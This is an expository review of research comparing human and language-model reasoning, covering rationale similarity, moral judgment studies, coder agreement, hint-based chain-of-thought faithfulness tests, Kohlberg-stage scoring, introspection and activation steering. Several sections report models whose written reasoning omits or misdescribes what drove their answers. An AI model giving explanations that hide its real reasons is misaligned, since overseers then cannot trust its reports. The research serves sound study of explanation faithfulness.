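cos θ = (X · Y) / (|X| |Y|)

X · Y is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |X| and |Y| are the lengths of the two lists when each is treated as an arrow in space. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means no similarity. Hua and colleagues measured agreement on the scores with a version of kappa that counts a two-point gap as four times as bad as a one-point gap.

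| Model | Agreement on scores (κ) | Similarity of rationales, same score | Similarity of rationales, one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .86 | .45 | .46 |
| GPT-4 | .83 | .43 | .48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .80 | .57 | .62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | .72 | .45 | .58 |
| OpenAI o1 | .66 | .60 | .61 |
| GPT-3.5 | .63 | .46 | .54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | .44 | .45 | .42 |

In Hua and colleagues' small sample, matching scores did not predict similar rationales. For six of the seven models, the rationales were on average more similar to the rater's when the scores differed, although Hua and colleagues conclude that they were consistently more similar when the scores matched. The differences are mostly small, and the Gemini 2.0 figure in the last column comes from one email. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, but o1's rationales were the most similar, even though its scores agreed much less.

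Text similarity is a poor measure of shared reasons, so it doesn't show that the models had different reasons. In a crude version of the method, the list of numbers counts the words in a text. "Clear structure, weak grammar" and "weak structure, clear grammar" then have a similarity of 1, although they give opposite reasons. Modern embeddings take account of word order and would distinguish these two, but texts about the same subject in the same vocabulary still tend to score highly. Texts that make the same criticism in different words can also score low, such as "The tone is too casual for a stranger" and "uses an inappropriate register".

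The way Hua and colleagues prepared the texts made this worse. They deleted common words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", so "the tone is not appropriate" would become almost the same as "the tone is appropriate". They also deleted all non-English characters, which would remove any Chinese phrase that a rater quoted as evidence. Because a second rater's rationales weren't available, we don't know whether .45 is low or about what two people would reach.

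Coders could compare the same rationales more directly by recording whether each one mentions grammar, vocabulary, tone and completeness, and whether it praises or criticises each. Two rationales that criticise the grammar and praise the tone would then match, whatever their wording.

Text similarity is better suited to checking whether a text stays on one subject. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) used it to compare a student's next spoken step with the step a model would produce at the same point, and to measure how closely each step followed from what the student had just said. The paper describes the models as too coherent, wordy and confident to pass for students. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models' reasoning stays coherent even when it fails.

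### Noticing and weighing moral considerations

In moral judgment, the main question about someone's reasons is often which facts they noticed and how much each one counted. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six models and a group of people without training in philosophy to do five things for each moral scenario:

1. Identify the morally relevant features.
2. Divide 100 points among them according to importance.
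3. Explain why each feature matters.
4. Reach an overall judgment.
5. Say what further information would help.

Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. The questions called both writers "participants". From these choices, the researchers estimated a score β for each writer with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every comparison as a contest:

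P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

For identifying features, people's answers scored 0 and GPT-4o's scored 0.33, which means that an assessor would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 58% of the time.

The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. For the second, Kilov and colleagues made 12 new scenarios from unpublished everyday stories. They removed morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details, as in real life, where someone who finds an injured person in the street also sees the person's clothes and the lighting. The table shows the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer. A dash means that this chance didn't differ reliably from 50%.

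| Model | Identifying features, published scenarios | Identifying features, new scenarios | Weighing features, published scenarios | Weighing features, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – | 57% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | – | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% | – | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

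On the published scenarios, no model did reliably worse than people on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying relevant features. On the new scenarios, three models did worse than people at identifying relevant features and none did better, but no model differed reliably from people at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a judgment. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than people at identifying what other information it would need.

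Kilov and colleagues think that published scenarios make models look better than they are because the writer has already picked out what matters. That is plausible, but the new scenarios differed in other ways. The models couldn't have seen them in training, GPT-4o had helped to rewrite them, and most of the assessors lived in Britain rather than North America. Giving everyone the same new scenarios, with and without the irrelevant details, would show how much those details matter by themselves.

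The human answers weren't typical either. Four to six people answered each published scenario and the researchers chose the best answer, but they used each model's first attempt. The models' success in the first experiment is therefore more impressive, and their failure in the second counts less against them. Choosing the best human answers may also help explain why professional philosophers did no better than the other people in the second experiment, although the assessors may not have valued what philosophers do well. The assessors could also have responded to style. To make the answers read alike, Kilov and colleagues suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers.

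Above all, the assessors judged which answer was better, not whether the two answers relied on the same considerations. If a model identifies what matters better than most people do, it differs from them in that respect. Comparing how people and models divide the 100 points among considerations would be more direct. Suppose a person and a model both condemn someone for breaking a promise to repay a friend. The person gives 60 points to the broken promise, 30 to the lost money and 10 to the friend's embarrassment, while the model gives 30, 60 and 10. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 30, so they place 30% of the weight differently even though they reach the same verdict.

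## How far stated reasons can be trusted

A comparison of stated reasons can go wrong if coders disagree about what an explanation shows, or if the explanation doesn't reflect what produced the answer. Even when all the coders agree that a model's explanation cites a victim's suffering, the suffering may have had no effect on the model's rating.

### When coders disagree

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) measured how often models notice something a problem requires but later drop or misuse it, a failure Beesetty calls Compositional Collapse. For instance, a model might note that a discount applies only to the first ten items and then apply it to all of them. Beesetty found that the result depended largely on how the failure was measured. Twelve models solved school maths problems in 11 languages, which gave 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the twelve,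 coded whether the answer in each record was correct and quoted any evidence of each kind of failure.

Native speakers of all 11 languages then judged 179 of the answers. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly about which answers were correct (κ = .932), but hardly at all about which wrong answers showed Collapse (κ = .093). The table covers the 142 answers that the native speakers judged wrong.

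| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: no Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Claude: no Collapse | 14 | 34 |

Claude and the native speakers agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. Claude found Collapse in 66% of the answers and the native speakers found it in 37%. At those rates, they would agree 45.7% of the time by chance.

To test whether Collapse is too vague for anyone to code, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language judge the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. The first and second human coders agreed at κ = .659 on the 121 answers that both coded definitely. Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions the human coders had used. On the 106 of those 121 answers that Claude also coded definitely, its agreement with the second human coders rose from κ = .147 to .636.

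Unlike the human instructions, Claude's original instructions told it to count things a model had invented as well as things it had noticed, required evidence of every kind of failure, included no example, and told it to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty can't establish which difference mattered most. The people in both human rounds also saw the same example, which may have led them to read the definition in the same narrow way.

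The percentages also depended on the order in which the software tested for the categories, because it labeled each failure with the first match. Half of the failures (50.1%) contained evidence of more than one category. The second was nearly always Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are right but a later error spreads through the rest. Collapse made up 76.4% of failures when the software tested for it first, but only 26.4% when it tested for it last. Swapping the tests for Collapse and Drift changed the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models.

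Some of the disagreement came from faulty problems. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems left out the fact that certain puppies had spots, so the text supported an answer of 11% while the reference answer was 89%. Claude found Collapse in 27 of 32 answers to these versions, while human reviewers found it in 4 and 8 in their two rounds. Overall, Claude found Collapse 1.81 times as often as humans did in the first round. Excluding those two problems in all languages lowered the ratio to 1.17.

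Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares models by their types of failure:

- Report how often one answer fits several categories.
- Change the order of the tests and see whether the results change.
- Have people code an independent sample that includes the hard cases.
- Trace any one-sided disagreement to the items that cause it.

The hard cases matter because an early sample showed almost no difference between Claude's rate of Collapse and people's. That sample covered six languages, mostly ones in which the models did well.

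The study covers one category and eight types of maths problem, so its figures won't apply to other coding schemes. But the same difficulties can arise with moral explanations. If an explanation appeals to both fairness and harm, a coder who must choose one label needs a rule for choosing, and that rule will affect how often each reason seems to occur.

Adding more model coders doesn't remove the need for human ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three other models then rated how thoroughly each analysis covered the steps of the court's legal test. Krippendorff's alpha (α), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as kappa does, was .41 among the three models and only .09 among the students. Yet each model's ratings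 had a rank correlation of only .16 to .33 with the students' average.

The students agreed more closely than .09 suggests. Their ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time, though chance would produce much of that agreement because most ratings were 4 or 5. Still, the average of three such ratings is noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula puts its reliability at about .23, which would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about .48. The best model judge's correlation of .33 is therefore better than it looks. The models also lost their advantage in consistency when they rated conciseness (α = .08). But the study does show that agreement among models can't substitute for agreement with people, since models may share tendencies that people don't.

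An explanation also can't be trusted just because it fits the model's verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compare pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages. The models could give reasons that supported their own verdicts even when people preferred the other reply.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can't tell this from the text alone, so they change something in the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines the test as comparing whether the change altered the decision with whether the explanation mentions the change. Suppose a researcher adds "your friend thinks this was fine" to a moral scenario, and the model's rating rises from 2 to 5. If the explanation mentions only the harm done, it leaves out what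 changed the rating.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on 12 open models that write a chain of thought before answering. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young then took the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint:

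faithfulness rate = cases that acknowledge the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

These rates depend heavily on the test. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, following a 2025 method from Chen and colleagues, who had found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, Young's coder accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement, and the company serving DeepSeek-R1 may have updated the model.

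Coders also disagree about whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic coding methods to the same 10,276 cases and reported overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the professor's hint, a method that began by searching for phrases such as "professor said" gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3%, while a method in which Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint gave 53.9%. A chain of thought such as "The professor favours B, but I'll check" mentions the hint but doesn't state that it decided the answer.

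How often models appear to acknowledge a hint also depends on which text the coder reads. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of cases the chain of thought acknowledged the hint and the final answer did not. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may omit it simply because they are short. Either way, a study that collects only a rating and a brief explanation could miss most of these acknowledgements.

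Some companies keep the chain of thought hidden. In Raina and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 used thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning on a typical case, but the summary OpenAI returned was empty half the time with the simplest prompt. Models are also solving more hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves researchers less to check.

#### Beyond hints

A hint can change the reasoning that researchers want to study. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, which chose the hinted answer 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. When the hint was present, most of the steps the model wrote had little effect on its answer. Its explanations might be more informative on ordinary questions without hints.

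Even on ordinary questions, a chain of thought could help a model without describing how it reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports an experiment from computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text didn't harm a model's performance on a formal task. Kambhampati compares such text to mumbling to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismisses some sceptical results from Apple as a quirk of obsolete models. Kambhampati's experiment shows that a model doesn't always need the content of the text, but newer models may sometimes use it.

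Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hints are becoming less useful for testing because newer models seldom fall for them. They instead tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other answers. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

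gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from explanations is the share of errors they remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But explanations from another model that had given the same answer worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. The difference suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions, but most of the gain didn't require it.

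Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Between 5% and 15% of all explanations, depending on the model that gave them, misled all five models that made predictions.

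*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a related pattern when the same model gave opposite answers to a question under different conditions. The model's written steps were almost as similar as when its answers matched, and only its final statement of what had decided the answer changed. GPT-4o was an exception, as its steps changed too. These results are a reason to doubt that the written steps always determine the answer, although similar wording can hide an important difference.

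### Advanced moral language

If a model's moral reasons don't fit its choices, the reasons may be only for show. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six moral dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife.

Other models sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At Stage 1, someone might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would be punished, and at Stage 4, because people must uphold the law. Stages 5 and 6 involve abstract principles, such as a right to life. The classifying models placed 86% of the responses in Stages 5 and 6. The figure for people is about 20%, with about half at Stage 4. Every tested model's average stage was at least 5.00, including one with only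 8 billion parameters, and larger models scored only slightly higher.

Some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that seemed to fit Stage 3 or 4 better. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models "moral ventriloquism", or talking like mature moral reasoners without reasoning like them. Overall, however, reasons and actions were fairly strongly associated (Cramér's V = .61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

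These results fall far short of showing that the models weren't reasoning. Developers train models to give answers that people consider ethical, and such answers tend to sound like Stages 5 and 6. The scale may therefore measure little more than how well that training worked, a risk of circularity that Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists also dispute Kohlberg's theory. The judges were models with similar training, and Kasat and colleagues didn't check the judges' classifications against human coding. The three judges gave similar average stages, from 5.35 to 5.47, but judges can produce the same average while disagreeing about individual responses.

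The mismatched actions are hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified people's reasons, not their choices. Someone could appeal to the right to life to defend stealing the drug, or to the pharmacist's equal rights to oppose it. Matching actions to stages therefore requires a further theory of what people at each stage would do.

Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at almost the same stage across the six dilemmas, and they take this as a sign that the models weren't responding to the details. But a stage is so broad that a judge who always reasons from rights could remain at Stage 5 while considering a wife's life in one dilemma and a patient's right to the truth in another. And if a stated reason didn't produce a choice, the model may have left out the reasoning that did. Kasat and colleagues accept that they would need evidence from inside the models to settle the matter.

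### How well people explain themselves

People leave out influences on their choices too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. *Stranger than Fiction* describes their best-known experiment, in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but didn't mention its position when they explained their choices. This resembles a hint test in which the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the hint. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their own behaviour by applying common theories of why anyone would act that way.

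The experiment may be weaker evidence about ordinary choices, because the researchers asked people to explain a preference between identical stockings, which they had no good reason to have. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters expected.

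The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that the value of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can usually report what they are attending to at the moment, such as the digit they are carrying in a sum. If asked after the task, they forget steps and may fill the gaps with guesses. If asked why, they may need information they never attended to, and working out an explanation can change how they do the task. By this standard, the think-aloud transcripts from the Game of 24 are better evidence of reasoning than a sentence written afterwards to justify a rating.

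More recent evidence suggests that people can sometimes explain their choices well even afterwards. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and how they had combined the attributes. The correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 in the study of films.

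People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes than about how they had weighted them. The standardised relationship between reported and estimated methods was only .22 to .27, compared with .52 to .74 for the weights. People may know more about which information they used than about the rule they applied to it, though the rule may also be harder to infer from their choices. Only 40% of participants weighed up all the attributes as economists traditionally assume. Morris and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone did, so they could have marked accurate reports as mistaken.

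*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains that people can report accurately on how they think by inferring it from what they do, without direct access to their own minds. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights and method the participant had used. These observers were less accurate than the participants, who therefore probably knew something that their choices alone didn't reveal.

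*Self-Interpretability* (2025) gave language models a similar test. The researchers trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for each attribute, then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each one. The models could report the weights they had learned, and further training made their reports more accurate. Models can therefore accurately explain at least some of their choices, as people can.

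### The reply that people misreport too

In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica argues that two kinds of report can both be imperfect without coming from similar processes. Jessica is responding to people who say it is unfair to demand faithful explanations from a model before describing it as reasoning, because we don't demand them from one another. Jessica adds that our idea of reasoning comes partly from inner experience, since we can often tell whether we are really thinking or only going through the motions.

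The argument about fairness is right that a false explanation doesn't prove that no reasoning took place. If it did, the stockings experiment would show that people don't reason. But people's mistakes in explaining themselves are no reason to believe a model's explanations or to think that the model reasons as people do. Researchers need to test the model's explanations before concluding either, and they should hold people's explanations to the same standard.

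If people and models both misreport their reasons, they could look more alike. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices with common theories about human behaviour, and a language model could learn those theories from text. A person and a model might then both say that they condemned someone for breaking a promise to repay a friend because it was a betrayal. But the person may have reacted mainly to the lost money and the model to the word "promise". Their ratings and explanations would match, although neither explanation would describe what produced the rating.

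Changing the scenario would expose a mismatch between stated reasons and ratings. Suppose a person and a model both give 60 points to the broken promise and 30 to the lost money. If those points are accurate, their ratings should fall more when the borrower never promised to repay than when the friend gets the money back from someone else. By giving both the same altered scenarios, a researcher can compare each one's stated weights with its ratings, and then compare the person's actual weights with the model's.

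## Evidence from thinking time and internal computation

If two people both rate an act 4, but one answers immediately and the other hesitates for a minute, they probably judged it differently. Researchers can measure how much work a person or model does before answering. With a language model, they can also inspect and change the internal computation.

### Seconds and tokens

Reasoning models are language models trained, mostly by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. A model's response time in seconds depends mostly on its hardware, so researchers compare the number of tokens in its chain of thought with people's response times. They usually take the logarithm of both, so that an increase from 100 to 200 tokens counts as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

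In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people and reasoning models on seven kinds of problem: sums in digits, sums in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. Within a task, the number of tokens that the open model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for each problem correlated with people's response times at .57 on average. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was .97.

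The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on seven data points. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took people and models the least effort and ARC grid puzzles took the most. Almost any measure of effort would rank arithmetic below ARC puzzles. The correlations within tasks are more informative, but they vary widely. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a range of .34 to .89, so token counts account for 12% to 79% of the variation in response times, depending on the task.

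De Varda and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "exhibit strong alignment with human reasoning behavior", both in which problems they solve and in how much thinking those problems take. The researchers didn't claim that the models recreate human intelligence. MIT News reports that the team still wants to know whether models represent information as the brain does.

Problem length might explain some of the match, since a longer problem takes people longer to read and gives a model more to repeat and discuss. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked this with problems that require finding the best explanation for some facts. Problem length correlated with people's response times at .67. After the researchers removed the effect of length from both measures, the token counts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, still correlated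 clearly with human response times.

The match doesn't extend to every task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared the number of tokens models wrote with people's response times on 50 items made from invented words. It found no general correspondence, although OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about items that took people longer. Judgments about invented words may depend on quick impressions of sound and spelling, which a written chain of thought records poorly.

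When a model answers directly, without a chain of thought, researchers can measure how close its decision was by the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gives to two answers. The difference is 2.9 for probabilities of .95 and .05, but only 0.2 for .55 and .45. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found smaller differences on the logic problems that people answered more slowly, even after controlling for whether the answers were right. A rating study could use this measure to test whether the model's decisions are also closer for the acts that people hesitate over.

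### Do the tokens do any work?

Vankov and colleagues objected that a correlation doesn't show what the tokens do. If a model solves harder problems by writing more tokens, cutting them should lower its accuracy. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the seven tasks at five levels of reasoning effort, including one with no chain of thought. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks.

Vankov and colleagues also tested people and the model on 12 sums, some with one-digit numbers and others with two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and may simply reproduce that pattern.

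In their reply, de Varda and colleagues argued that the traces are linked to accuracy and do reflect what makes a problem hard. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, followed the reply's approach with 168 arithmetic problems and two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested whether the models wrote more for subtraction than addition, for problems that need carrying than for those that don't, for three numbers than two, and for two digits than one. Testing these four contrasts across two models, two formats and three effort settings gave 48 comparisons, and the models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of them.

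That score overstates the evidence. The effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons made three times. Three numbers also take more text to state than two, which might lengthen a trace even if the problem is no harder. Carrying provides the most useful comparison, because 36 + 59 requires it but is no longer than 36 + 52. Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote reliably more for carrying in digits. Uniform wordiness is unlikely to explain that difference. The result also shows that the model can respond to difficulty within arithmetic, even if the response is too small to stand out in 12 problems.

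Hu and Wang also found that the match with human times stayed almost the same at low, medium and high effort, which they see as a sign that it is a stable result of training. But they warn that the result is weak evidence if the effort setting doesn't change the length of the traces, and on arithmetic it didn't. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. Doubt about whether the setting changes trace length also weakens any conclusion from the accuracy results at the three effort levels. Vankov and colleagues ran a much stronger test by removing the chain of thought entirely.

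De Varda and colleagues have shown that token counts predict human response times on several kinds of reasoning problem. Vankov and colleagues have shown that GPT-OSS-120B didn't need most of its tokens to reach the right answer. Its token counts also correlate with human times, so the correlation can arise even when most of the tokens matter little. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's tokens are equally dispensable. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had little effect on answers to maths questions, while the other steps had more effect.

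Unnecessary tokens can still be related to difficulty. When a person rechecks a hard sum that was already right, the answer gets no more accurate, but the extra time still shows that the sum seemed hard.

There is also evidence against the suggestion that models copy the length of their training examples. Hu and Wang cite a study of models that learned by imitating the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The imitators' average correlation with human times was .34, compared with .64 for the models they imitated. If copying long solutions were enough to produce the match with human times, the imitators' correlation should have been higher. Training by reward could still teach a model to write more about problems that look hard, whether or not the extra text helps.

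Cutting traces short at different points would help to settle this. In Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a simulation shows what to expect. Suppose a trace contains some useful work followed by padding, and the padding is p times as long as the useful part. The model then needs only this share of the trace:

share needed = 1 / (1 + p)

If the padding is as long as the useful work, the model will do just as well with half the trace. If there is no padding, cutting even the last fifth will often prevent it from reaching the right answer. Researchers could shorten the traces of many models in this way and compare the results with those of people under time pressure.

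### Success, failure and giving up

Even a perfect correlation between token counts and response times across problems wouldn't show how people and models behave when they get stuck on the same problem. Wang studied this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problems in the data that de Varda and colleagues released.

| Task | People: length of successes compared with failures | Models: length of successes compared with failures |
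|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive judgments | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC puzzles, people who failed tended to stop sooner than people who succeeded, perhaps because some gave up and guessed. Models instead wrote more when they failed. Wang also found that the models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, even allowing for their length.

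The model data contain one attempt per model at each puzzle, so they compare different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. If weaker models are also wordier, that could produce some of the difference. On relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight mistakes. But Wang found the contrast on ARC puzzles when comparing people with each of the four models that had enough data. The same puzzles can therefore be hard for both people and models, even when the two respond to difficulty in opposite ways.

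### Reading and steering a model's activations

Token counts also exclude any computation a model does without writing it down. De Varda told MIT News that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when its answer is right, so the real computation probably happens in a form that isn't language.

As text passes through a model's layers, each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with the model's answers. But a pattern can predict an answer without helping to produce it, just as the noise of an engine predicts a car's speed without turning the wheels. To find out whether the model uses the pattern, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. This is a causal intervention. One common form, called steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations:

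h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is the direction and α is how hard the researcher pushes.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 layers, judge 175 statements on subjects such as abortion. The model either chose between supporting and opposing each statement or rated it from 0 to 9. The researchers found the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28, a statement's position along this direction correlated at .89 with the model's final choice.

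Pushing the activations one way along the direction raised the model's ratings, and pushing the other way lowered them. Pushing activations might disturb a model's answers in general, so the researchers also tested it on choices between pairs of words. It strongly affected the choice between "correct" and "incorrect" but had no reliable effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana".

The same direction also separated true statements from false ones, such as statements about whether "a" comes before "b". A model's rating of how good something is may therefore depend partly on a general approval signal that it also uses for facts. Some neuroscientists think the human brain puts different rewards on one common scale, which sounds similar, but Lu and colleagues tested only models.

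The steering also changed the reasons the model gave. When pushed towards the wrong answer, the model wrote that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary because "i" comes before "h". An explanation that fits a model's rating may therefore have the same cause as the rating, so it doesn't independently confirm how the model reached that rating. Because steering is an artificial disturbance, it shows that the direction can drive both the rating and the reasons, but not how much it does so without interference.

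### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes trace a whole calculation. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing out any steps. They identified internal features that respond to properties such as a number being near 60 or ending in 9, and traced which features influenced which others. They then suppressed or activated features to check that the answer changed as expected.

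The model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit. Suppose the first route puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97. The numbers being added end in 6 and 9, so the second route gives a last digit of 5. Any ten whole numbers in a row include exactly one that ends in 5, and here it is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method most people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. It had presumably learned this explanation from text, separately from learning how to add.

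Mistakes wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two methods. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry will answer 85. A model will also answer 85 if its estimate is ten too low, from 78 to 87, and its last digit is correct. The intervention can distinguish the methods because it acts on one route at a time. Disturbing only the estimate should produce an answer that is wrong by a multiple of ten and still ends in 5, while disturbing only the last digit should leave the answer close to 95.

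People also sometimes estimate a sum or check its last digit. But combining these two routes involves different intermediate information and a different rule from carrying, so the model doesn't share the reasoning strategy of people who add by carrying.

### Shared pattern matching

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, by Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, uses interventions to argue for a similarity between people and models. It contrasts two accounts of everyday reasoning. In the first, people apply an abstract model of how the world works, whatever the details of the situation. In the second, they match the whole situation, including its details, to patterns they have met before.

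In the study, 142 people and 46 language models chose between two ways to complete a short scenario. For example, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north, because turning around doesn't move it. The answer is the same for a painting to the north of Ali, so someone who applied an abstract rule should find both versions equally easy. People chose correctly 64% of the time for distant places and 58% for nearby objects. They also did well when soup was on a stove that Ali turned on, but often chose the wrong answer when the soup was on the table and should have got colder.

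Studdiford and Lupyan used 11 kinds of scenario and asked about causes in some versions and outcomes in others, which gave 22 averages. Across these averages, the answers of Google's Gemma 4 12B had a correlation of .89 with people's accuracy. The researchers also retested a second group of 70 people on questions they had got wrong. People tended to repeat their mistakes and defended them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

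Studdiford and Lupyan changed single words and found that some of the models' artificial neurons responded to the particular content and others to the causal structure. When the researchers disturbed these neurons, the ones that responded to content were disproportionately responsible for the models' match with people.

This is good evidence that the models match people because the models respond to details, not because of the abstract structure they also represent. It only indirectly supports the claim that people share this process, because the researchers intervened on the models and inferred the human process from similar behaviour. That inference assumes that matching answers come from matching processes. The paper discusses the possibility that people instead have an abstract model of the world but apply it unreliably because of limited time or memory. Some people may also have assumed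 that the stove was relevant because the scenario mentioned it, and concluded that the soup was on it.

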